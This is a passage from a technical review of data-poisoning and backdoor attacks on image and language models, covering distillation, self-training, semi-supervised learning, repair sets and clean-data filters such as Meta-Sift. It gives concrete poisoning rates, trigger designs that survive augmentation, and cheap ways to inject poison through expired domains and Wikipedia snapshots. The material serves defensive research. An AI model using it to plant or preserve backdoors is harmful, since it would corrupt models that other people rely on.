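Research on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. According to a summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), models needed more poisoned examples to reach a given attack success rate when the examples were packed into fewer batches. The researchers suggest that this rate depends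 mainly on how many poisoned examples the model sees, but also on how many updates include one. If this holds for distillation, random shuffling helps the attacker because it spreads the 25 images over nearly all the updates.

De Muri and colleagues came closest to measuring how backdoor transfer in distillation varies with the amount of data containing trigger words. They built a trigger from three common words and split a public set of instructions into those with at least one of the words and those with none. They distilled a student on the second group only, then repeated the distillation while adding back more and more of the first. The larger the share of instructions with a trigger word, the more strongly the backdoor passed to the student. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the three words, which were far more common than those with two or three. A set that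 contained the full trigger would presumably pass on the backdoor with fewer examples, because the teacher would give the harmful answer outright.

For image models, *INK* (2023) describes an attack whose trigger is a feature that already occurs in trusted data. The backdoored teacher then becomes a "poisoned labeler" for ordinary images, and students distilled from it had an attack success rate similar to the teacher's or higher.

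Nobody appears to have measured how the ASR of Pang and colleagues' partly reset student rises with the contamination rate. The closest experiments use other training methods or the attacker's own labels.

### True labels and the suspect model's labels

A triggered image can help a repair if it has the right label. Suppose a defender fine-tunes the suspect model itself on a stickered stop sign that a person has labelled "stop". With an ordinary classification loss, the slope for each class's score is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. The model gives the stickered sign scores of 0, 6 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.002, 0.995 and 0.002, so the slope for "stop" is −0.998. An ordinary stop sign, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, has a slope of only −0.133. The stickered sign therefore pushes the model towards "stop" about seven times as hard, and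 it does this on an input that activates the backdoor.

If the suspect model labels a triggered image, the label is "speed limit". The slope for that class is −0.005, so fine-tuning hardly changes the model and the backdoor stays. In a partly reset student, which no longer gives "speed limit" such a high probability, training on the same label restores the backdoor.

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that triggered images can help remove a backdoor. Its method repairs models that work with images and text by keeping the triggered inputs from the training data but pairing them with new, neutral responses. When the researchers varied the poisoned share of the training data from 10% to 50%, the ASR after repair always stayed below 3%. Without repair, or with other defences, the ASR generally rose with the amount of poison.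 The researchers suggest that more poison also gives their method more triggered inputs with harmless responses, which suppress the backdoor.

A triggered image's true label helps remove the backdoor only when the image comes from outside the target class. Clean-label attacks exploit this by training the model on triggered, correctly labelled images from the target class to implant the backdoor.

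Training on only the suspect model's top answer, without its probabilities, offers no protection from triggered images, because the top answer is already the one the attacker chose. Top answers can be much safer when the trigger is absent. The students that Mansurov and colleagues trained only on the teacher's written answers did not pick up its refusal backdoor, because the prompts did not contain the full trigger and so did not set off refusals. If the set had included triggered prompts, the written answers to them would have been refusals.

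Combining the outputs of several models does not help either if they all have the same backdoor. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) considers organisations that each train their own model and then repeatedly distil the models' combined outputs back into each model, using a shared public dataset. If that dataset contains triggered examples and every model has already trained on it, the combined output for a triggered input leans towards the target class. Each round of distillation strengthens the backdoor in all the models.

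A teacher without a backdoor would label a stop sign with a trigger sticker "stop", so ordinary triggered images would do no harm. To exploit such a teacher, an attacker has to change the images further, as Ma (2025) did in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*.

### Self-training on contaminated images

Self-training shows the danger of a suspect model's labels most clearly. A model trained on a small labelled set assigns labels, called pseudo-labels, to a larger unlabelled set. The same model or a new one then trains on those pseudo-labels and assigns new ones for the next round. Early rounds usually include only the images the model is most confident about, since its other pseudo-labels are more likely to be wrong.

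*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines attackers who can poison only the unlabelled images. They cannot label their images, so they have to find images that the model will give the pseudo-label they want. When a defender uses self-training to repair a model that already has a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have this problem, because the model will assign the desired label to any image with the trigger.

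Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*. They treated 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images as labelled and the other 80% as unlabelled. They added a small patch to 10% of the labelled images and changed their labels to the target class. VGG-16, an image network, had an accuracy of 81.45% and an attack success rate of 100% when trained on the labelled part.

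They ran four rounds of self-training from this model, then trained a network from scratch on the final pseudo-labels. They never used the original labels in self-training, because the attacker had chosen some of them. They pseudo-labelled only the unlabelled part of the data in two runs and both parts in the other two.

| Images that received pseudo-labels | Triggered share of these images | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
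|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled part, clean | 0% | 80.06 | 0.81 |
| Unlabelled part, 10% triggered | 10% | 72.22 | 100 |
| Both parts, unlabelled part clean | 2% | 81.25 | 99.98 |
| Both parts, unlabelled part 10% triggered | 10% | 76.45 | 99.98 |

In the first run, the suspect model labelled 40,000 clean images, and a network trained on those labels had almost no trace of the backdoor, which agrees with the results of distillation on clean images. In the third run, the unlabelled part was still clean, but the labelled part contained 1,000 triggered images, 2% of all the images. Although the researchers had thrown away the attacker's labels, the backdoor came back almost completely. Pal and colleagues' explanation is that the model associates the trigger so strongly with the target class that it most likely assigns the attacker's label again.

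The final network started with new weights, so it can only have learned the backdoor from the pseudo-labels. Resetting all of a student's weights therefore doesn't protect it against triggered images. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the third run had the highest accuracy of the four.

Choosing the most confident pseudo-labels may even make the problem worse by favouring triggered images. In the first round, the method selects at most 1,200 images per class from the 40,000 unlabelled images, 4,000 of which had triggers in the contaminated version. Zeng and colleagues note in *META-SIFT* that models usually have a lower loss on poisoned examples than on clean ones. If that was true here, all 1,200 images selected for the target class could have been triggered. This might also explain why accuracy fell to 72.22% in the second run, but Pal and colleagues do not examine which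 images the method selected.

Plain self-training also failed to remove the backdoor in an experiment with a much larger set. Pal and colleagues used all of CIFAR-10 as the labelled part and added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, 1% of them with the trigger. Self-training left the ASR at 99.98% for one patch and 100% for another, although only about 2% of all the images had the trigger. The poisoned labelled part again received pseudo-labels and might have been enough on its own to preserve the backdoor, so the experiment does not show what 1% contamination of the unlabelled images would do by itself. Their own defence, which strongly alters some of the images before the model labels them, reduced the ASR considerably but also lowered accuracy.

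### Small amounts of poison in labelled repair sets

Pal and colleagues' contaminated sets all contained at least 1,000 triggered images. Experiments with labelled repair sets have used far fewer, but those images carried the attacker's labels.

*META-SIFT* tested two repair methods, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, on a traffic-sign model with a patch backdoor and an attack success rate of 97.4%. I-BAU trains the model to withstand a simulated trigger. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger for each class, picks out the one that looks abnormal and trains the model to ignore it. Each method used 1,000 labelled images.

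| Repair method | ASR with a clean set (%) | Poisoned images added | ASR with the contaminated set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 12.58 | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82 |
| Neural Cleanse | 18.83 | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67 |

Both methods add an artificial trigger to some of the repair images and keep the correct labels, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. A poisoned image has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so training on it strengthens that link. Zeng and colleagues say I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images because it adds its artificial trigger to fewer images. With fewer examples to weaken the backdoor, a few poisoned ones are enough to outweigh them.

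The two methods were tested at different contamination rates, but the comparison is still informative because I-BAU did worse than Neural Cleanse with only about a quarter as much poison.

Other defences that use a clean set were just as fragile. One detector normally found 99.95% of the poisoned images in a training set, but only 3.11% when one of its 100 reference images was poisoned. A method for telling backdoored models from clean ones went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing when 1% of its reference images were poisoned.

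The poisoned traffic signs would have helped the repair if a person had relabelled them correctly. Relabelling them with the suspect model would have achieved almost nothing, because that model assigned 97.4% of triggered images to the target class. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger for a defender who uses the suspect model's pseudo-labels. It is a less direct guide for Pang and colleagues' method, which resets part of the student and doesn't train it against an artificial trigger.

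Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, found an even sharper effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For each repair image, their method searches for a faint perturbation of the whole image and a patch, each of which changes the image's features as much as possible. It then trains the image encoder to give both altered versions the original's features, while a second loss term keeps images close to their captions. The repair set had 20,000 images, 20 from each ImageNet class, with captions made from the class names.

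In one experiment, researchers added triggered images with the target class's caption to the unlabelled set, then used the set to repair a model whose backdoor used a patch optimised against CLIP. The repair made ten passes over the data.

| Triggered images added to 20,000 | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 19.03 |
| 2 | 68.68 |
| 5 | 83.08 |
| 10 | 87.28 |
| 20 | 98.80 |
| 100 | 99.95 |

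Two triggered images, shown ten times each, were enough to preserve most of the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and just over 61% regardless of the number of triggered images, so again it could not be used to detect the surviving backdoor. The effect is far stronger than in Singh and colleagues' repair of CLIP, where 50 poisoned images among 250,000 left an ASR of 10.7%. The reason is unclear because the methods, triggers and number of passes all differed.

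Wang and colleagues suggest that the triggers and false captions reinforce the backdoor until they overwhelm the repair. The other part of their method may also contribute. It treats the encoder's features for the unaltered image as correct and trains the encoder to preserve them when the image changes slightly. If the image has the trigger, those features already resemble the target class's, so the encoder learns to preserve that resemblance. This requires no captions, so it would also affect a defender with unlabelled images. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

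### Why more clean images may not help

A defender who suspects the set contains a few triggered images might add clean ones to dilute them. This reduces e and therefore the weight of the triggered term in the loss formula. But clean images can also help a model learn that the trigger is what matters.

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to the corner and labelled them all as 7. They fine-tuned the classifier on these and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Then they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never carried the patch in training. The classifier labelled 9.8% of these test images as 7.

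When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set, that figure rose to 60.5%, even though the share of poisoned images fell from 20% to about 4%. Without the added images, the classifier could fit the data by treating the digits 0 to 4 as sevens, with or without a patch. The clean images ruled that out and left the patch as the only explanation. When the researchers instead added 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from the amount of data alone.

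The researchers found the same pattern in distillation. A language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 sequences of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. A student trained on these sequences never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 sequences that the same model had written for other prompts without the German instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

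They explain this with a simple regression model, in which the student attributes the unusual behaviour partly to the trigger and partly to the task it is training on. The strength of the resulting backdoor, from 0 to 1, is:

strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same kind. The constant a describes how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c describes how hard it is to link it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples produce a backdoor of strength 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. The strength cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, so a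 very small number of poisoned examples produces only a weak backdoor.

A defender's unlabelled set already has this contrast, because it contains both stickered and ordinary stop signs. Adding more ordinary stop signs may therefore make the sticker easier to pick out. Unrelated images provide less contrast, but they also contain less of the information that keeps the student accurate.

Enough dilution did weaken the backdoor in the number-sequence experiments. The student needed about 500 poisoned sequences among 100,000 clean ones to learn it, and the effect weakened once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 25 triggered images and batches of 256, the average would fall below one only if the set had more than 6,400 images. Pang and colleagues' repair used 2,500.

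A defender should not rely on this threshold. When Wang and colleagues added two triggered images to their 20,000, one appeared on average every 150 or so batches, and the ASR was still 68.68%. Their model began the repair with a working backdoor, so the triggered images only had to preserve it, while Clarke and colleagues' students had to learn one from scratch. Pang and colleagues' student falls between these two cases, since it begins with a damaged backdoor and most of the teacher's weights.

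## Poison designed for unlabelled data

An attacker who adds ordinary triggered images to a repair set relies on a backdoored model to label them. A defender could instead take the labels from a trusted model, or train a new model that infers the labels during training.

But the attacker still chooses the images, and the labels depend on them. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs images that carry the trigger and that the labelling model already assigns to the target class.

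| Image with the sticker | Label from the backdoored model | Label from a trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | Speed limit | Stop |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| Stop sign altered so that the trusted model misreads it | Speed limit | Speed limit |

A clean-label attack can use speed-limit signs with stickers on them. If there are enough of these signs and no other signs have the sticker, a model can learn to identify the class by the sticker, which is simpler than recognising the numbers. The altered stop sign exploits a different, known weakness: changes that a person barely notices can change an image classifier's prediction.

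### A trusted teacher and a poisoned distillation set

Ma and colleagues tested poisoned images that a clean teacher misclassifies. The teacher was a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the student was a smaller network with random starting weights. The attacker wanted the student to classify any deer with a small white patch as a frog. The poisoned images were photographs of deer with the patch, altered so that the teacher classified them as frogs.

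The researchers added the patch to otherwise unaltered test photographs of deer and measured the ASR. The attack would fail on these photographs if a student had learned to respond only to the alterations.

The student's training loss combines the labels in the dataset, which the attacker can falsify, with the teacher's outputs. When the student trained only on the labels, ordinary poison (images of deer with the trigger patch, falsely labelled "frog") worked almost every time. Its attack success rate (ASR) fell as the teacher's outputs got more weight, and was close to zero when the student trained on those outputs alone. The teacher classifies these images as deer despite the patch, so the student learns to do the same.

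With unlabelled data, the student trains on the teacher's outputs alone, so the attacker controls only the images. The misread images still worked in this setting. The researchers tried eleven standard ways of altering an image, and four of them gave an ASR of 99% or more, compared with 3% for a student distilled on clean data. Students trained with the two most effective alterations were 81% to 82% accurate on clean images, compared with 77% for the student distilled on clean data, so accuracy again did not reveal the backdoor.

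The other seven alterations had ASRs between 6% and 97%. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the student learning whichever feature is easiest to learn. If an alteration leaves a more reliable mark on the images than the patch does, the student associates that mark with "frog", and the patch alone has no effect. The attack works best when the teacher misclassifies every poisoned image with high confidence and the patch is the clearest feature the images share.

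Shrinking the student from 11 million parameters to 3 million did not help, as the ASR stayed between 99% and 100%.

They repeated the experiment with ten ImageNet classes, using computer-generated images that looked like Chihuahuas but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats. With the teacher's outputs alone, the ASR was 90% to 94% for three combinations of teacher and student, compared with 9% to 22% without poison. For one of these combinations, accuracy fell from 77% to 51%, which a defender with labelled test images would notice.

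These experiments used a lot of poison, with one poisoned image for every deer in the training set. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the researchers replaced between 10% and 100% of the deer photographs with poisoned ones. At 10%, or 500 images (1% of the whole training set), the ASR was about 75%. The paper does not state whether the student in this test also trained on the attacker's labels, so the ASR may be lower for a defender who uses only the teacher's outputs.

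Each dataset also had only one pair of classes. Deer and frogs may be easier or harder to confuse than other pairs, and an ASR measured only on deer can't be compared with one measured on all the other classes.

The attacker also has to know the teacher well enough to check that it misclassifies each image. A private teacher makes that harder, but many defenders would use a popular public model, which the attacker can download too. A trusted teacher therefore protects against ordinary triggered images, but it does not make the distillation set safe.

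### Models that label their own training data

Modern semi-supervised learning works like self-training without the separate rounds. The model trains on labelled and unlabelled images together and updates its pseudo-labels as it goes. It has no backdoor at the start, but it changes with every batch, so poisoned images can influence the labels it assigns later.

FixMatch, a widely used algorithm of this kind, makes two copies of each unlabelled image. It alters one copy lightly, by flipping or shifting it, and the other heavily, for example by changing its colours or covering part of it. The loss on the image is:

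L = H(ŷ, p_heavy) if the highest probability in p_light is above 0.95, and 0 otherwise

Here p_light and p_heavy are the model's probabilities for the lightly and heavily altered copies, ŷ is the most probable class for the lightly altered copy, and H is the classification error. The model therefore trains only on images it is already confident about, and it learns to predict the same class when the image is hard to recognise.

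*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) presented the first attack that used only unlabelled images. It poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled set to make models misclassify one particular image, so it was not a backdoor. Comparable attacks on labelled data that keep the labels correct needed to poison about 1%. More accurate training methods were also more vulnerable, because they are better at spreading a label from one image to similar ones.

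Backdoors were harder to plant. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, tried several existing attacks on semi-supervised models and found three reasons why they failed:

- Some poisoned images came from outside the target class. The model gave them their correct labels or a mixture of labels, so it did not link the trigger to one class.
- Some triggers were small patches, which the heavy alterations often cropped out or covered.
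- Some triggers were finely tuned patterns that stopped working once the image changed slightly.

They avoided all three problems by using images from the target class with a faint pattern repeated across the whole picture. The model labels these images correctly once it has learned the class, and some of the pattern survives every alteration. The table shows the ASR for five algorithms. The attacker poisoned 0.2% of the training data in every case except UDA on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% was enough.

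| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 (%) | House numbers (%) | STL10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 51.1 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| UDA | 81.5 | 95.5 | 57.1 | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 | 50.1 | 49.8 | Not tested |

On CIFAR-10, 0.2% is 100 images. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, and it sometimes rose.

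When Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images from 0.1% to 0.5%, the attack was weaker at both ends of the range. With too many poisoned images, some got labels other than the target class, so the model had several labels to associate with one pattern. The attack was also weaker against classes that the model recognised poorly, because fewer of the poisoned images got the target label.

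Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, confirmed how much the choice of class matters. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images from the target class, 1% of the training set, and got an ASR of 87% to 97% with six algorithms. When the poisoned images came from various classes, the ASR with FixMatch dropped from 97% to 8.8%, about chance for ten classes. The attack was less reliable on house numbers, with an ASR of 29% to 80%.

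The attackers in these studies know different amounts about their victim. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacker knows the classes but has no access to the training data or the model's architecture. Feng and Li's attacker needs images similar to the victim's. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* extends the threat to models that group images without labels, but assumes the attacker knows the architecture and training objective.

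### The labels of poisoned images during training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele looked more closely at the pseudo-labels. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images and poisoned 500 images from the target class, again 1% of the training set. They varied how strongly they distorted the poisoned images before adding the trigger.

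| Distortion | Mean ASR, FixMatch (%) | Mean ASR, training with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 32.9 |
| Moderate | 93.6 | 82.6 |

The highest average reported for any attack is 96.9%. Without distortion, the results varied widely between target classes. The attack was weak for cars and ships, perhaps because they have distinctive features that the model can use instead of the trigger.

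Strong distortion made the attack fail against FixMatch, even though it still helped when the attacker could set the labels. The model no longer classified the distorted images as the target class and instead gave them pseudo-labels from many classes. The trigger therefore did not predict any one class, so the model did not learn to use it.

Moderate distortion leaves most of the poisoned images recognisable, and these create a weak link between the trigger and the target class. The model has low confidence on the rest and comes to rely on the trigger to classify them, which strengthens the link. In one test, making 25 of the 500 images much harder to recognise slightly improved the attack, but doing the same to 125 caused it to fail.

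The backdoor also appeared suddenly. The attack success rate stayed low for many training steps, then rose sharply as the model switched nearly all the poisoned images to the target class, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes. A defender who checks the pseudo-labels early in training could therefore find nothing wrong.

Connor and Emanuele's attack failed when they poisoned less than 0.6% of the data, but a third of that share was usually enough for Shejwalkar and colleagues. The two teams used different triggers and trained for different lengths of time, so neither figure is a safe limit for other models.

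Soft labels may offer some protection. In a single test on one target class, the attack success rate was 99.6% for FixMatch, which trains on the model's top answer, and 59.5% for UDA, which trains on the model's probabilities. However, UDA was more vulnerable than this in two of the three tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

Pang and colleagues only crop and flip the images used in their distillation. Small patches that heavier alterations would remove are therefore more likely to survive, so an attacker would have less need for a pattern that covers the whole image.

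### Defences against these attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to repair their backdoored models by fine-tuning them on the labelled part of the training set. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR only from 88.1% to 81.5%. Neural Attention Distillation did best, but it still left an ASR of 64.0% and lowered accuracy by five points.

One reason may be that the labelled part had only 100 images. The model had also already trained on those images, so fine-tuning on them may have changed little.

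They also tested two defences that do not repair a finished model. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training images whose loss falls unusually fast, because a trigger is easier to learn than an object. It failed here because the heavy alterations kept the loss on poisoned images about as high as on clean ones. STRIP looks for test inputs whose classification stays the same even when the defender changes them a lot. It caught more than 90% of triggered inputs for FixMatch on house numbers but failed for the three other models.

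Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, designed a defence for semi-supervised training called Backdoor Invalidator. It has three parts:

- It blurs the images slightly to weaken fine, repeated patterns.
- Early in training, the model learns which classes an unlabelled image does not belong to. Linking a trigger to one class is easy, but learning to rule out every other class because of it is harder.
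- Later, the defence blends unlabelled images with labelled ones from various classes, so that the trigger appears alongside many different labels.

The table compares it with earlier methods against Shejwalkar and colleagues' trigger, with 0.2% of the data poisoned and FixMatch as the training algorithm.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: ASR (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: ASR (%) | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy (%) |
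|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.5 | 90.7 | 79.4 | 64.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 80.6 | 91.5 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 59.8 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 56.8 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 92.6 | 94.4 | 90.3 | 69.7 |
| Backdoor Invalidator | 2.5 | 93.4 | 3.2 | 65.4 |

The earlier methods removed little of the backdoor even though these models had 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, so a shortage of labels cannot fully explain why the methods failed.

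Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy does not fall, but they acknowledge in the text that it sometimes does, and on CIFAR-100 it fell by nearly six points. Blurring alone cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 8.9%, so much of the protection depends on the trigger being a fine pattern. An attacker who expected the blur could try a coarser trigger. The blending step requires labelled images, which a defender who relies on distillation may not have.

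Ma and colleagues suggest defending against poisoned distillation sets by rejecting images whose label changes when the defender alters them slightly, but they do not test this. Feng and Li tested a detector, DePuD, which looks for unlabelled images that differ visibly from the labelled ones. It detected conspicuous patches but could not distinguish Feng and Li's own faintly altered images from clean ones.

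### How an attacker could get images into the set

All these experiments start with the poison already in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how it could get there. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names in these lists have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it.

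They estimated that for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.12% of the smaller Conceptual 12M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of faces from 2014. Older datasets are more vulnerable because more of the domains that host their images have expired.

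The researchers bought some of the domains and recorded the requests to see whether people still download these lists. They sent back no images, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned LAION-400M or another large collection, Conceptual Captions, in this way, and found none.

Control over 0.01% of a collection is well below the 0.2% to 1% that the semi-supervised attacks used. If a defender drew 2,500 repair images at random from such a collection, the chance of getting any of the attacker's images would be about 22%. But a defender repairing a traffic-sign model would search for traffic signs. If domains that host those images were for sale, an attacker could concentrate on them, and the attacker's share of the defender's images could be much higher than 0.01%.

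Less poison may be enough when the model under repair already has a backdoor. In the *GARD* experiment, two triggered images among 20,000 (0.01%), both with captions naming the target class, preserved most of the backdoor. The buyer of an expired domain cannot change the captions, but can choose images whose existing captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, trying to make a model misclassify single chosen images rather than to plant a backdoor. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the collection, and kept the original captions. A CLIP model trained on the altered copy misclassified the chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

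Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, although they expect limits on editing speed to keep the real figure lower.

A dataset's publisher can protect later users by recording a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. The publishers added hashes to six of the datasets after the researchers warned them. Checking hashes discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Hashes also offer no protection against images that were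 already poisoned when the publisher recorded their hashes.

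## Selecting clean examples from an untrusted set

A defender who has only untrusted images can try to pick out the clean ones and repair the model with those.

### Precision and recall

The precision of a selection is the share of selected images that are clean, and its recall is the share of all clean images that are selected. Precision matters far more than recall for repair.

A filter that keeps only a few clean images can be better for choosing repair data than one that keeps them all but lets some triggered images through. Suppose that 500 images in a set of 50,000 carry a trigger, and a filter removes 400 of them and no clean images. Its recall for clean images is 100% and its precision is 99.8%. A defender who draws 1,000 repair images at random from what is left will get two triggered ones on average, and two were enough to preserve most of the backdoor in one CLIP repair. A filter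 that keeps only 1,000 images, all of them clean, has a recall of just 2% but gives the defender a repair set with no triggered images.

Zeng and colleagues call the search for such a subset the data sifting problem. Most defences that rely on a clean set need no more than about 1,000 images, so the defender can discard anything doubtful. Ordinary outlier detection instead prioritises catching as many bad examples as possible. The defender also doesn't know which attack to expect, so a useful method needs high precision against all of them.

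### Existing filters

Zeng and colleagues tested five ways of scoring how suspicious an image is. They applied each to poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and selected the 100 least suspicious images from every class. For three of the attacks, the table shows how many of the 100 images selected from the target class were clean.

| Selection method | Cats labelled as dogs (%) | Patch, false labels (%) | Faint trigger, correct labels (%) |
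|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Distance from the average image of the class | 92.0 | 63.0 | 90.0 |
| Distance from a typical image reconstructed from the model | 93.3 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Spectral filtering of the model's features | 82.7 | 76.0 | 94.0 |
| Loss early in training | 69.0 | 67.0 | 82.0 |
| Influence of the image on its own loss | 72.0 | 70.3 | 88.3 |

None of the filters came close to producing a pure set, and many did worse than random choice. The most striking failure is the zero in the last column. That filter uses the poisoned model to estimate what a typical member of the class looks like. The estimate probably includes the trigger, which makes the poisoned images seem the most typical.

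The loss filter shows why one simple rule cannot cover every attack. It treats images with a low loss early in training as suspicious, because triggers are easy to learn. But images with randomly wrong labels have a high loss, so the filter tends to select them. When 20% of the labels were random, about 90% of the images it selected had wrong labels.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also reports that no fixed loss threshold precisely separates poisoned from clean images. Its method instead uses the loss to find poisoned images. It keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, makes the model unlearn the other half, and repeats the split. The images that still have a low loss are then mostly poisoned, and a model trained on them can help filter the rest.

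### Human inspectors

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and had three people inspect each set. The inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and the label correct.

| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images that inspectors missed |
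|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the image | 5 | More than 86% |

The inspectors also flagged about 9% of the clean images. They flagged fewer than 14% of the poisoned images with correct labels, so they did little better than chance on these attacks.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 images, eight of which are poisoned but correctly labelled, and pays people to inspect all of them. If the inspectors miss 86% of the poisoned images, about seven of the eight remain. They also discard about 90 clean images by mistake, so the poisoned share falls only from 0.80% to 0.76%.

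This example combines figures from different attacks. Eight poisoned images in 1,000 ruined an I-BAU repair, but those images had a visible patch and false labels. Inspectors miss only about 11% of such images, so about one of the eight would remain. The damage that seven correctly labelled poisoned images would do to the same repair is unknown.

Using pictures larger than CIFAR-10's, which are only 32 pixels wide, did not help people find poisoned images in a test by Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. They told 20 people what triggers usually look like, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. Two of the three image collections had high-resolution photographs. The participants chose the wrong image 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

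Inspection is even harder without labels, because the inspectors probably caught most of the falsely labelled images by noticing the wrong label. A defender could show them the suspect model's answers instead. Anyone would see that "speed limit" is wrong for a photograph of a stop sign, but checking every answer effectively means labelling the images.

### How Meta-Sift works

Suppose a model has trained only on ordinary traffic signs with correct labels. For a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit", it predicts "stop", so its loss on that example is high. Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues developed, looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part predicts the labels of the other part as badly as possible:

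choose B to maximise Σ L(θ_B, z_i) over all z_i outside B, where θ_B minimises Σ L(θ, z_j) over all z_j in B

Here B is the part used for training, z_i is an image with its label, θ_B is the model trained on B, and L is the classification error. B must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from every class. The size condition reflects the assumption that poisoned examples are a minority. Without it, the method could just as well select the poisoned part, since a model trained on poisoned examples also does badly on clean data.

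Finding the best split exactly would require training a model for every possible B. Meta-Sift therefore gives each example a weight v_i between 0 and 1 and solves a smoother problem:

choose v to maximise Σ (1 − v_i) L(θ_v, z_i), where θ_v minimises Σ v_i L(θ, z_i)

The higher an example's weight, the more it counts towards training and the less it counts towards the test. Adjusting 50,000 separate weights would still be slow, so a small network with 100 nodes computes each weight from the example's current loss. Only this network and the classifier need training.

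The two parts of the problem depend on each other, because every change to the weights changes which classifier is best. After one ordinary pass over the data to warm up the classifier, Meta-Sift makes a second pass and alternates between the two parts in every batch:

1. The classifier takes a trial step, using the current weights.
2. The weighting network changes in response to the trial classifier's losses, so that low weights go to the examples the classifier predicts badly.
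3. The classifier returns to its earlier state and takes the step again with the new weights.

All the weights start close to 1 and the method stops after this second pass, so most of them stay high. This roughly enforces the rule that B contains most of the data.

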